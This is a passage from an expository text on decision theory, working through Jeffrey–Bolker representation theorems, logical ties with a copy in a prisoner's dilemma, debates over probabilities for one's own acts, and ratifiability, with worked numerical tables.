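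It is hard to know whether anyone's preferences are unbounded. An agent with unbounded preferences has no best or worst proposition, but the same is true of some agents with bounded preferences. Jeffrey gives a necessary and sufficient condition, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque", and one can't easily check whether the agent in the dilemma meets it. Her payments range only from $0 to $5, so they alone don't make her preferences unbounded.

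Comparative beliefs can also fix the probabilities. Suppose the agent ranks propositions by likelihood as well as by desirability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1964 theorem by Villegas that two probability functions on an algebra of this kind must be identical if they rank all propositions in the same order. The walker would then only have to compare the likelihood of sun with that of various coin-toss results. This gives up on deriving all her beliefs from her preferences, but she still doesn't have to report any numbers.

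Bradley instead adds preferences between conditional prospects, such as "if it rains, the trip is cancelled". This gives him unique probabilities without requiring comparative beliefs or an axiom that relies on expected utility as much as impartiality does. But he must assume that suitable further conditions can offset the difference in desirability between any two prospects. He admits this is a strong assumption, though he thinks it only makes the proof easier.

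### Why the independence condition fails

For lotteries with given probabilities, expected-utility theory usually includes an independence axiom. If someone prefers A to B, she must also prefer a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise to the same lottery with B in place of A. Savage's sure-thing principle expresses a similar idea for acts. The analogous condition for propositions would be that if A ≻ B, then (A or C) ≻ (B or C) for any C incompatible with both.

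This fails in the office example. If a better view raises office A's desirability from 2 to 2.1, the employee prefers A to B. But "A or C" is worth about 3.07, while "B or C" is still worth 3.5. She prefers "B or C" because it makes the best office more likely.

Whoever designs a lottery can give C the same weight in both cases, but the weights in a disjunction depend on the probabilities the employee already assigns. If A and B are equally probable, C has the same weight in both disjunctions, and the condition holds. Otherwise, restoring the condition would require changing the employee's beliefs about where she will work. Broome gives the example of making tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss, although a coin toss can't affect the weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that an agent keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what.

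The dilemma shows the same effect. Defecting pays more whatever the copy does, but the disjunction of the two outcomes in which the agent cooperates is worth more than the disjunction of the two in which she defects. This is because joint cooperation accounts for 90% of the first disjunction's probability, while the $5 outcome accounts for only 10% of the second's. A ranking can therefore satisfy all of Bolker's axioms and still put cooperating above defecting. Savage's axioms rule out such a ranking when the states are the copy's two acts.

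Although the theory drops independence, it is no more permissive about unusual attitudes to ordinary lotteries. If an agent cares only about money and agrees with the stated chances on every ticket, the desirability of buying a ticket is the expected utility of its prizes, so her preferences between tickets satisfy independence. Independence fails only where the combined propositions have different probabilities.

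### The costs of the axioms

No finite algebra is atomless, so the theorem does not apply to the dilemma if the agent distinguishes only the four joint outcomes. As with Savage's P6, one can add an endless series of coin tosses, but the agent must then rank every proposition about them. In a review of expected-utility theories, Fishburn lists a finite version of the theory that Domotor published in 1978. The general approach therefore probably does not require atomlessness, although Bolker's proof does.

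*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to study agents who are unsure what they value. An arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and at first each sees dividing it as a single option. On reflection, they distinguish giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind from doing the reverse. An atomless algebra is useful here because an act can always be divided further in this way, and each part is still a proposition with a probability and a desirability.

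London and Mohseni prove that under broad conditions an agent should expect to gain by refining her options before choosing. Suppose the baker values "divide the orange" at 5, and expects to discover two equally likely ways of dividing it, one worth 8 and the other worth 2. The average is still 5, but she will get 8 if she can choose between them. The proof assumes that her present valuation equals the one she expects to have after reflection, so the gain comes from choosing more precisely, not from optimism about what she will find. London and Mohseni add that an agent may have only finitely many acts even if her algebra is atomless, because her control over what she does may be less precise than her descriptions of it.

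The ordering axiom is also demanding, but for a different reason: it requires an agent to rank any two propositions, however complicated or remote from her concerns. Bradley denies that rationality requires this, remarking that nobody has to hold opinions about everything. Jeffrey's agent avoids some of the comparisons Savage required, since she need not rank acts she thinks impossible. But her algebra must still contain every disjunction of its members, including infinite ones, and few people have considered how they would rank learning that one of infinitely many coin sequences had occurred.

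Giving probabilities to acts is controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi objects that an agent cannot make sense of probabilities for the acts she is choosing between, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that such probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. Without probabilities for her acts, "I cooperate or I defect" would have no definite desirability between 1.40 and 2.70, and Bolker's theorem could not represent the agent's ranking.

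The algebra also does not distinguish the propositions she controls from those she doesn't. "I cooperate", "the copy cooperates" and "it rains" all have the same formal status. Herrmann regards this as the main gap in an otherwise attractive picture of an agent who sees herself as part of the world, and proposes to fill it with a condition on her probabilities. Roughly, she takes herself to control which of several propositions is true if her probabilities for them follow their desirabilities. Bolker's axioms do not impose this condition, so anyone applying the theorem must specify separately that she can choose between cooperating and defecting but cannot choose what the copy does.

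## Correlated and logically tied copies in the Jeffrey–Bolker algebra

The agent's algebra contains "I cooperate", "the copy cooperates", and every combination of them formed with "and", "or" and "not". Four of these combinations, called cells, determine her payment. Her probabilities for the four cells are enough to express how closely she thinks the two acts are tied. The table gives five opinions she might hold, in all of which she thinks she is as likely to cooperate as to defect.

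| Opinion about the copy | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the copy cooperates | Both defect | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tie | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| 90% chance of a match | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | $2.70 | $1.40 |
| 90% if she cooperates, 70% if she defects | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | $2.70 | $2.20 |
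| 90% chance of a mismatch | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | $0.30 | $4.60 |
| Certain match | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | $3.00 | $1.00 |

In Savage's framework, the cooperator needed match states for a symmetrical tie and four response states, with one superfluous probability, for an unequal tie. In the Jeffrey–Bolker algebra, the propositions are the same for both ties, and only their probabilities differ. The superfluous probability disappears because the cells don't include what the copy would have done if the agent had acted differently.

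The algebra also distinguishes options that Savage's framework merged. "I cooperate" and "I defect" are two propositions, each with its own value, even when the two acts have identical payments. The cooperator can prefer the ticket that pays ($5, $1) to the one that pays ($3, $0) without contradicting her preference for cooperating, because "I take the first ticket" is a different proposition from "I defect".

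Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, explains why theorems built like Savage's lack propositions about the agent's own acts. An event is a set of states, so a proposition is not an event if even one state leaves open whether it is true. When the states are the copy's acts, each state leaves open whether the agent cooperates and whether the agent's act matches the copy's. Elliott points out that letting states depend on acts doesn't solve the problem.

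### The impossible cell

Now suppose the agent knows that she and the copy run the same computation on the same input. "I cooperate and the copy defects" is then the impossible proposition, which the ranking excludes. "I cooperate" and "the copy cooperates" are true in the same worlds, and since a proposition is a set of worlds, they are the same proposition. That proposition is worth $3, and "I defect" is worth $1.

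A Savage table with the copy's acts as states needs an entry for every act in every state, including the two mismatches. If the organisers change both mismatch payments to $2, cooperating pays $3 if the copy cooperates and $2 if it defects, while defecting pays $2 and $1 in the same two states. Dominance now favours cooperating, even though nobody could ever receive the changed payments. Jeffrey's values for cooperating and defecting are still $3 and $1.

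A causal theorist might answer that a payment can matter even if nobody ever makes it. A fine that deters everyone is never collected, but it still explains why people obey the law. But the fine works because people know what would happen if they broke the law. Under a logical tie, the causal theorist still has to say what would happen if two runs of the same computation gave different results.

An agent may be certain that her copy will match her even though a mismatch is logically possible. She then gives a mismatch probability zero. The ranking in Bolker's theorem omits null propositions as well as impossible ones, so it can't distinguish a correlation she is certain of from a logical tie. This is a loss for someone like Lewis, who would defect against a partner certain to match him because he thinks he would do worse by cooperating. That comparison involves a mismatched cell, which the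 ranking omits.

### Richness and austerity

Herrmann makes the treatment of the agent's own acts and of impossibilities into a general argument for Jeffrey's framework. In his dissertation, and again in 2025 with Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein, he asks what a decision theory needs if an agent is to see herself as part of nature. It should satisfy two requirements:

- Richness: the model includes everything the agent reasons about, and she has the same kinds of attitudes to propositions about herself as to any others.
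- Austerity: the model includes only what she thinks is genuinely possible.

Both requirements refer to the agent's own view of the world, so someone who believes in magic may have magic in her algebra.

Savage's framework has no proposition "I cooperate", so it cannot state the tie between an agent's act and her copy's. Under a logical tie, it also requires her to rank acts by payments she knows she cannot receive. Bolker objected to asking a person for preferences "about events or lotteries he feels cannot occur".

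Herrmann finds a further lack of richness. Savage's ranking determines what the agent would choose from any set of acts, but not how she comes to believe that those acts are available. That belief can change her view of everything else. For example, if she became convinced that she could defect while her partner cooperated, she would have to conclude that her partner was not an exact copy.

Herrmann connects these requirements with embedded agency, a problem that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant posed in artificial intelligence research. Textbooks in that field usually describe an agent as a device that sits outside its environment, receives inputs and returns outputs. Demski and Garrabrant want to describe agents that are part of the environment they reason about. Herrmann's example of the textbook kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers only computable environments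 but is not itself computable, so no environment it considers contains an exact copy of it.

A defender of Savage could avoid the impossible entries by using the response state "the copy does what the agent does" and giving it probability 1. Cooperating would then pay the agent $3, and defecting would pay $1. But the rectangular field assumption would still require an act that pays $5 in that state, and Savage's framework would still not assign a probability to cooperating.

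Austerity is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. People reason from assumptions they are sure are false, for example when they prove a theorem by contradiction, and someone certain that she won't jump off a cliff can still consider what would happen if she did. Austerity still allows a form of causal decision theory, since Herrmann accepts Joyce's definition, which revises probabilities only by supposing propositions that have positive probability. But the agent's causal argument for defecting relies on the $5 and $0 payments, and austerity removes both from the model when she is certain of a match.

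### What the ranking leaves open about the tie

A ranking that obeys Bolker's axioms usually fits many combinations of probabilities and desirabilities, and the strength of the tie between the copies can differ from one combination to another. To work out an example, we need to know what the finer parts of each cell are worth, so we assume that desirability is constant within each cell. If both players cooperate, for instance, the agent doesn't care how a coin lands or what the weather is like, so every more detailed description of joint cooperation is also worth $3.

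We can apply the transformation in Bolker's uniqueness theorem to the 90% match with c = 0.1 and d = 0.795. Since V(T) is 2.05, cV(T) + d equals 1, as the theorem requires. The transformation multiplies each cell's probability by (0.1 × payment + 0.795). If a is 1 and b is 0, it divides the cell's desirability by the same factor.

| Cell | Old probability | Factor | New probability | Old desirability | New desirability |
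|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 1.095 | 0.49275 | 3 | 2.74 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.05 | 0.795 | 0.03975 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the copy cooperates | 0.05 | 1.295 | 0.06475 | 5 | 3.86 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 0.895 | 0.40275 | 1 | 1.12 |

The chance that the copy matches her is now 0.49275/0.5325, or about 0.925, if she cooperates, and 0.40275/0.4675, or about 0.861, if she defects. Cooperating is worth about 2.54 and defecting about 1.50. The ranking of propositions has not changed, so we cannot tell from it whether she has these probabilities or expects a 90% match either way.

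All the probabilities stay positive as long as c lies between about −0.34 and 0.49. As c increases over that range, the chance of a match rises from 0.78 to 1 after cooperation and falls from 1 to 0.64 after defection.

The online essay *probability is real and value is complex* illustrates this freedom geometrically by drawing each proposition as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal length is the proposition's probability, and its height is the probability times the desirability, so its slope is the desirability. Placing the arrows of two incompatible propositions end to end gives the arrow of their disjunction. Rotating the whole diagram changes the probabilities and desirabilities but preserves the order of the slopes, provided every arrow still points to the right.

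In the essay's example, a traveller chooses between two paths in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left to a swamp worth −0.5. At first, her choice of path is no evidence about which world she is in. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the same preferences also fit a traveller who thinks Left World is about 25% likely if she goes left and 69% likely if she goes right. So the ranking may not even show whether the agent believes there is a tie. Savage's axioms rule out such a rotation, though in the essay's view they do so by cheating.

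If the agent is certain that the copy will match her, every representation of her ranking assigns probability 0 to a mismatch. This is because each transformation multiplies a cell's probability by a factor, so a null cell stays null. The ranking still doesn't determine how likely she thinks she is to cooperate, which can be anything strictly between 0 and 1.

None of this affects the evidential rule, since every representation ranks the acts in the same order, but it matters when we ask what the agent believes. Elliott describes two responses to representations that differ even on which propositions are more likely. One can say that they contradict each other, so at most one is right, or accept that a person's mind may have several accurate descriptions. In the original representation, the agent thinks joint cooperation and joint defection equally likely, and in the transformed one she thinks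 joint cooperation more likely. The second response seems strained here, because she can presumably tell us which of these is her opinion.

One such comparison fixes the probabilities. If she considers joint cooperation and joint defection equally likely, c must be zero and both match probabilities must be 0.9. Stipulating that each dollar is worth one unit has the same effect, because after the transformation the first dollar adds 1.12 to her desirability, the next two add about 0.81 each and the last two about 0.56 each. Both the comparison and the stipulation add information to her ranking of propositions. Bolker's theorem allows a representation with the cooperator's real beliefs about the copy, but her ranking alone doesn't determine those beliefs.

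The ranking is also hard to observe. As Elliott notes, Savage's preferences are supposed to be visible in choices, while Jeffrey's are closer to desires. Other people can see whether the agent cooperates, but they can't give her a choice between "both of us defect" and "only the copy defects", since she controls only her own act.

### From the copy's act to the agent's own

If the agent knows of a logical tie and has a probability for the copy's act, she has the same probability for her own. "I cooperate" divides into "we both cooperate" and "only I cooperate", and the latter has probability zero. Likewise, "the copy cooperates" divides into "we both cooperate" and "only the copy cooperates", which also has probability zero. So she gives "I cooperate" and "the copy cooperates" the same probability as "we both cooperate".

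An imperfect tie also fixes her probability p of cooperating, provided she knows the tie's strength. With a 90% match, the probability that the copy cooperates is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. If she thinks the copy is 70% likely to cooperate, p must be 0.75. Her opinion of the copy leaves p undetermined only if there is no tie.

Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who both object to probabilities for one's own options, would reject this conclusion. Levi summed up their view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". According to Elliott, Spohn used the same equation in the opposite direction, to argue that if the agent has no probability for her own act, she cannot have one for anything that depends on it probabilistically. In the dilemma, she would then have opinions about what the copy will do if she cooperates and if she defects, but no unconditional opinion about what it will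 do.

Such an agent can still follow the evidential rule, which needs only the conditional probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The causal rule needs the unconditional probability that the copy cooperates, which she could only place between 0.1 and 0.9. Defecting would still be best by the causal rule because it dominates, but in a game without a dominant act the rule might not determine a choice. Herrmann mentions that act probabilities matter in some versions of causal decision theory when an agent's acts are correlated with hypotheses about what depends on them, as they are in a game against a copy.

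Elliott questions Spohn's inference because ordinary people's probabilities aren't coherent enough for the equation to hold. That reply isn't available to anyone using Bolker's theorem, which makes the agent's probabilities coherent. Elliott's other objection is more useful here. He is confident today that he will choose a drink with caffeine tomorrow, and after choosing it he will be confident that he did. On Spohn's view, this confidence must vanish while he decides and then return, which standard rules for revising probabilities by learning do not allow. If the agent has a copy, the gap would extend to the copy's act in another room. The agent could have an opinion about that act the day before, and a bystander could have one throughout, but the agent would lose hers as soon as she began to deliberate.

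### Betting on one's own act

One of Spohn's arguments for the view concerns bets. Suppose we offer the cooperator a bet that she will defect. Defecting lowers the value of the game from $2.70 to $1.40, so she will take the bet and defect if her net gain from winning is more than $1.30. She would risk $100 to gain $1.40 as readily as she would risk $1, because she can make sure of winning by defecting. The odds someone will accept usually reveal how probable they think an event is, but here the odds make no difference to whether she bets.

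Bets on the copy's act have a similar problem if she follows the evidential rule. A ticket that pays x dollars if the copy defects adds 0.1x to the value of cooperating and 0.9x to the value of defecting, so she switches to defecting once x exceeds about 1.63. If the betting argument were sound, it would therefore cast doubt on her probability for the copy's act as well as for her own.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz examines this argument and a related one of Levi's. He replies, as Herrmann reports, that offering a bet on an act changes the act's probability, so the bet can't measure the probability the agent had before. He adds that the argument would also exclude probabilities for acts in the distant future, which Spohn and Levi want to allow. In Levi's version, the agent has to state a price for a bet on her act, and she would do best to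 settle on an act and name a price that treats it as certain. Joyce answers that this price reveals her opinion after deliberation, not during it.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi says that neither he nor Spohn considers act probabilities contradictory without further assumptions. He says their point is that these probabilities play no useful role in deliberation, which is a weaker claim than the title suggests. It is nearly true of Jeffrey's formula, under which the acts are worth $2.70 and $1.40 whether the agent thinks she is 50% or 80% likely to cooperate.

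Several replies accept that point but deny that it settles the matter. Elliott observes that people clearly have wishes about which events occur, though Savage's theory makes no use of how strong those wishes are. Rabinowicz suggests that a deliberator might spend less time on options she thinks improbable. Joyce thinks that act probabilities are needed to explain what it is to regard an act as under one's control. Alan Hájek argues against the thesis at length in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He ends with his own case, saying that he is about to have a glass of wine and is highly confident, though not certain, that it will be red.

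Liu and Price instead derive the thesis from what philosophers call transparency. Someone asked whether she believes it will rain usually thinks about the weather, not about herself. Likewise, someone asked whether she will cooperate thinks about whether to cooperate. But transparency concerns a person's view of her own present state of mind, and the copy gives her another source of evidence. If she had seen the copy cooperate in ninety of a hundred similar games, she could infer something about her own act, just as a bystander could.

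Levi's most difficult argument concerns the rules of choice. Suppose that the agent knows she will choose rationally and has worked out which acts are best. She must then give every other act probability zero. But according to Levi, she can't regard an act as available if she is certain she won't perform it. So she regards only the best acts as available, and a rule for choosing the best available act excludes nothing. Frederic Schick showed that she needn't believe she is rational, since knowing which rule she follows, whatever it is, leads to the same result.

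Hájek replies that someone who is certain she will choose red wine can still choose white. Joyce argues that nothing outside the agent stops her changing her mind, and that by doing so she would change her evidence about what she will do. Herrmann objects that both replies give her powers she is certain she will never use, which violates austerity. He grants Levi's point about the moment of choice, but holds that an agent who is still deliberating has more to learn about her options and so can be uncertain which one she will take.

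If Herrmann is right, the argument from copies and Levi's argument apply to different times. While the agent deliberates, she may think that she and a logically tied copy are each 50% likely to cooperate. As she makes up her mind, both probabilities move together to 1 or to 0. This seems a better description than Spohn's, on which she would have no opinion about what the copy will do until she had decided.

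### Certainty about one's own act

Levi's moment of choice is also a problem for Jeffrey's formula. Suppose the agent becomes certain that she will cooperate. Then "I defect" is null and has no desirability, and "I cooperate" has the same desirability as the necessary proposition T. She preferred cooperating to T when she was undecided, so becoming certain that she will get what she prefers seems to make her indifferent between it and T.

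If she is 99% sure that she will cooperate, cooperating is worth $2.70, defecting is worth $1.40 and T is worth about $2.69. Only at 100% does defecting have no defined value. With a logical tie, "the copy defects" also drops out of the ranking, so she can no longer say how bad it would have been to learn that the copy defects.

In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce describes Jeffrey's reply, which distinguishes the agent's desirabilities before she decides from those afterwards. With a 90% match, T is worth $2.05 beforehand and $2.70 once she is sure of cooperating. The 65-cent rise shows that she regards herself as better off, even though she is now indifferent between cooperating and T.

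Joyce accepts this, but points out that it doesn't let the agent compare the acts she has rejected. Suppose she could also have left the game with $2. Before deciding, she ranked cooperating first, leaving second and defecting third. Once she is certain of cooperating, leaving and defecting are both null, and she can't use the formula to say that leaving would have been better news than defecting. People often make such comparisons when they justify what they did.

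Joyce solves this with Rényi–Popper measures, which take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. P(S given B) can then have a value even when B has probability zero. An agent who is sure she will cooperate can still think the copy 90% likely to defect given that she defects. Defecting keeps its value of $1.40 and leaving keeps its value of $2, so she can still compare them. Bolker's theorem cannot supply these probabilities because it covers only propositions that aren't null. Joyce therefore proved a more general theorem that starts from comparative beliefs as well as preferences.

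The repaired values still measure how good an act would be as news. In Joyce's example, someone who has irrevocably decided to take the extra thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem can now say that refusing it would be better news without implying that refusing would have made her richer. Someone certain to defect against her copy can say the same about cooperating.

With the repair, Jeffrey's theory also distinguishes a mismatch that is conceivable but has probability zero from one that is contradictory. In the first case, the agent can suppose that she cooperates while the copy defects, and value that at $0. In the second, there is no world for her to suppose, even with the changed definition of conditional probability.

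Herrmann would presumably resist the repair, because it adds attitudes to things the agent is sure won't happen. He suggests that many remarks about rejected acts are about future choices. If he tells a friend that she made the wrong move in a board game, he is pointing out something she should consider next time. This explanation works well for a player who expects more games against her copy, but it is less convincing for a player who plays only once and might still want to say afterwards that leaving would have been better news than defecting.

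### When the agent doesn't know what her program does

So far the agent has known how closely she and the copy are tied. Suppose instead that she thinks it 80% likely that the copy runs her program on the same input, and that otherwise its choice has nothing to do with hers and is as likely to be one act as the other. In Jeffrey's framework, "the copy runs my program" is just another proposition. If it is true, cooperating is worth $3 and defecting $1. If it is false, they are worth $1.50 and $3.00. The averages are

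cooperating: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.70

defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.40.

These are the values for a 90% match, so she can be 90% confident of a match by being 80% confident of a logical tie. The mismatches are possible in this case, and she ranks them. If she later learns that the copy runs her program, they drop out of the ranking and the values become $3 and $1. In the Jeffrey–Bolker algebra, her doubt about the tie is doubt about an ordinary fact, whether the machine in the other room runs her program. With Savage's response states, she could represent that doubt only as uncertainty about how to understand "if I cooperated".

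She may also know that the tie holds without knowing what the program will return. This is harder to represent, because logic determines what a given program returns on a given input. If the program will return "defect", then "I cooperate" contradicts the description of the program and its input. If her algebra contained only logically possible worlds in which she runs that program, the desirability of cooperating would be undefined, and she could not compare it with defecting.

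Herrmann proposes building the algebra from "personally possible" worlds, those the agent has not ruled out, even though some may be logically impossible. He credits the basic idea to Ian Hacking and cites Barton Lipman's construction for uncertainty about logical facts that bear on a decision. In the dilemma, she would include worlds where the program returns "cooperate" and worlds where it returns "defect", but not worlds where the same program returns both, because she knows enough logic to see that this can't happen. The acts are worth $3 and $1 as long as her probability that the program returns "cooperate" is strictly between 0 and 1.

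On this approach, the mismatched cells drop out of the ranking because the agent knows that her act and her copy's are logically tied. An agent who had the same program but had not noticed that two runs of it must agree could give a mismatch positive probability and rank it. She would learn from working through the program as she might from an observation, by ruling out worlds.

The proposal lets the agent be uncertain of a mathematical fact, but her propositions must still form a Boolean algebra, so she can't doubt what follows from them by "and", "or" and "not". Elliott adds that an algebra large enough to include everything an agent could believe may also include many propositions she has no opinion about.

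The theorem also doesn't specify what probability she should assign to her program returning "cooperate". She could look for evidence, for example by running similar programs, but she can't always finish the calculation before she decides, since if the program is her own deliberation, finishing the calculation is the same as deciding.

A shortcut could even do harm. Suppose that before comparing the acts, she finds what she takes to be a proof that the program returns "defect", and becomes certain that it does. Cooperating then becomes null, and Jeffrey's formula no longer gives it its value of $3. If she chooses the best act still in the ranking, she defects and gets $1, and her belief turns out to be correct. Herrmann quotes Skyrms's warning that decision theory "must walk a tightrope between too much self-knowledge and too little". With Rényi–Popper probabilities, she could still value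 cooperating at $3 after becoming certain that she would defect, but only if she counted a world where the program returns "cooperate" as one she could still suppose.

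## Representing the agent who defects: ratifiability and theorems based on supposition

The cooperator fits the Jeffrey–Bolker framework because she performs the act she ranks higher. The defector has the same beliefs and also cares only about dollars, so a ranking that describes her correctly must value cooperating at $2.70 and defecting at $1.40. That ranking puts cooperating first, as it would at any match probability above 5/7, yet she defects. Savage's framework has the reverse problem, since it can represent the defector but no probabilities for the copy's two acts can represent the cooperator.

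One might instead let the ranking record what she would do, and so put defecting above cooperating. Armendt argues that such a ranking violates impartiality, the axiom that makes all tests for equal probability agree. He works through Newcomb's problem and explains how to adapt the example to a dilemma between twins. In the running example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent will find $2 in the street tomorrow, whatever either player does. Compare two propositions:

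- A: she defects, the copy cooperates, and she finds nothing.
- B: both players cooperate, and she finds the $2.

Both leave her with $5, so she is indifferent between them. Armendt sees no reason to doubt that she is also indifferent between "A or the copy defects" and "B or the copy defects". That follows if she assigns each of the copy's acts its overall probability of 0.5. She expects $0.92 if the copy defects, including the possible windfall, so each disjunction is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.92, or $2.96.

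By impartiality, she must then stay indifferent if we replace "the copy defects" with any other proposition incompatible with A and B. Suppose we replace it with "both players cooperate, and she finds nothing". The disjunction of this proposition with A is "the copy cooperates, and she finds nothing", which is worth $3.20 because she may still get $5 by defecting. Its disjunction with B is "both players cooperate", which is worth $3.02. She prefers the first disjunction, so she violates impartiality.

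An agent who ranked these propositions by their value as news would satisfy impartiality. A is eleven times as probable as B, so "A or the copy defects" is worth $1.29 to her and "B or the copy defects" is worth $0.96. She is therefore not indifferent between them at the earlier step, so impartiality requires nothing further of her.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, concludes that Jeffrey's rule of choice is at fault, not his account of preference. He separates the theory of "pure" rationality, which concerns what beliefs and desires an agent may hold together, from the theory of choice, which concerns how she should act on them. On this view, the defector has an ordinary Jeffrey–Bolker ranking and is right not to choose the act at the top of it. But the ranking doesn't distinguish her from the cooperator, so representing her choice requires more than the ranking.

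### Judging an act after deciding on it

Jeffrey added ratifiability to his theory in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). A decision is ratifiable if the act decided on is at least as desirable as every alternative, given the probabilities the agent would have once she had made that decision. The test relies on the difference between deciding and doing, since an agent can decide to cooperate and then, through some slip, defect. Jeffrey's algebra can contain both "I decide to cooperate" and "I cooperate", so it can also contain "I decide to cooperate but defect".

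Suppose the agent's act and her copy's are correlated only through their decisions. Once she has decided to cooperate, she thinks the copy is 90% likely to cooperate, and she would still think so if she slipped and defected. Once she has decided to defect, she thinks the copy is 10% likely to cooperate, whether or not she slips.

| | After deciding to cooperate | After deciding to defect |
|---|---|---|
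| Value of cooperating | $2.70 | $0.30 |
| Value of defecting | $4.60 | $1.40 |

The decision to defect is ratifiable, but the decision to cooperate is not, because after deciding to cooperate she would do better to defect. The expected utility of defecting exceeds that of cooperating by 1 + q, where q is the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating can therefore never be ratifiable as long as slips between decision and act carry no information about what the copy does.

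This looks like what the defector needs, since every number in the table is a desirability in Jeffrey's sense and the test makes no reference to causes. *Choice and Action* also defends Jeffrey by analysing the difference between choice and action, and concludes that we can do without the "encumbrances" of causal decision theory.

The test requires that the agent might fail to carry out her decision. If she were certain to do whatever she decided, "I decide to cooperate but defect" would be null, and there would be nothing to compare with cooperating. The test would then give no verdict unless the theory were extended to null propositions.

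### Correlated slips

In van Fraassen's version of the dilemma, the players' slips tend to occur together. Suppose the copy always makes the same decision as the agent, and each player slips 20% of the time. The copy slips with probability 0.8 when the agent slips and 0.05 when she doesn't. So if she decides to cooperate, the copy cooperates with probability 0.95 when she does cooperate and 0.20 when she slips and defects.

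| | After deciding to cooperate | After deciding to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cooperating | 0.95 × 3 = $2.85 | 0.80 × 3 = $2.40 |
| Value of defecting | 0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 1 = $1.80 | 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = $1.20 |

Now only the decision to cooperate passes. Having decided to cooperate, the agent hopes that she won't slip, because a slip would be a sign that the copy had slipped too. But her slip wouldn't cause the copy to slip, so a causal theorist will say that she should still defect. With the 0.95 unchanged, the decision to cooperate would also pass under a weaker correlation, provided a slip lowers the probability that the copy cooperates to about 0.46 or less.

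Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober tried to exclude such cases by requiring slips to be symmetrical. As Armendt states the condition, a slip from defecting to cooperating must be as probable as a slip from cooperating to defecting, given what the copy does. The example violates this condition because the probability that the agent decides to defect but cooperates alongside the copy is 0.08, while the probability that she decides to cooperate but defects against a cooperating copy is 0.02.

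Eells and Sober argue that the more an agent expects her act to conform to the correlation whatever she decides, the less sense it makes to apply standards of rational choice to her. Armendt replies that this is so only in the extreme case, where deliberation makes no difference to what she does. The agent here carries out four in five of her decisions, so it seems odd to say that she has no real choice.

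One could repair the test by leaving out the evidence that slips provide. Skyrms defines ratifiability with Savage's formula, using states that the agent doesn't influence. An act passes if it has the highest Savage expected utility once she conditions on performing it. In van Fraassen's case, a cooperating agent thinks the copy 92% likely to cooperate, so cooperating is worth $2.76 and defecting $4.68. For a defecting agent, cooperating is worth $0.24 and defecting $1.32, so defection is again the only act that passes.

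But this version needs a partition of causally independent states, which Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. As Skyrms points out, once one has such states, it is simpler to choose the act with the highest Savage expected utility.

### Where ratifiability and causal value part

Ratifiability does not always pick out one act. Skyrms describes a "mean demon" that predicts the agent's choice perfectly and arranges for it to turn out badly. She would lose 50 if the demon correctly predicted act 1, 100 if it correctly predicted act 2, and nothing if it were wrong. Whichever act she settles on, the other then looks better, so neither is ratifiable. Skyrms also describes a "nice demon" that gives her 1 if it correctly predicts act 1 and 2 if it correctly predicts act 2. Here both acts are ratifiable, although act 2 yields twice as much.

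Armendt discusses a case from Eells and William Harper in which a reliable predictor forecasts whether the agent will choose C.

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast something else |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. If the agent settles on A, the predictor has probably not forecast C, and B looks better. If she settles on C, A looks better. But A has the highest causal expected utility for an agent who starts out thinking that C was the more likely forecast. Eells and Harper think she should choose B, while Armendt thinks it "perfectly plain" that she should choose A. He grants that she may learn something by observing her own deliberation and that she should use what she learns, but he regards it as only a pleasant coincidence when the best act is also ratifiable.

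Skyrms proves a result that further narrows the conflict. If an agent knows that she will choose the act with the highest Savage expected utility, and knows how she would break ties, she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In the dilemma against a copy, such an agent would be certain from the start that she will defect. "I cooperate" would then be null, and the value of $2.70 that creates the mirror problem would be undefined. The defector in the running example thinks she is equally likely to cooperate and to defect, so she can't know both of these things about how she chooses.

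### Jeffrey's later doubts

In the later chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey reports that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases". He then asks whether Newcomb problems are decision problems at all. He suggests that in a genuine decision, the agent's probability for each state conditional on each act stays constant while she makes up her mind, and only the probabilities of the acts change. He calls this condition rigidity, and takes it to show that she regards her act as promoting the state and not merely as a sign of it.

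Correlations that come from a shared disposition fail the condition. Suppose the agent thinks that she and her copy share one of two dispositions, each initially 50% likely. One makes each player about 94.7% likely to cooperate, and the other makes each equally likely to defect. Given the disposition, the players act independently. This produces the familiar 90% chance that their acts match. Now suppose that as she deliberates, she becomes 99% confident that they have the cooperative disposition.

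| Probability of the cooperative disposition | Copy cooperates if she cooperates | Copy cooperates if she defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | $2.70 | $1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | $2.84 | $4.24 |

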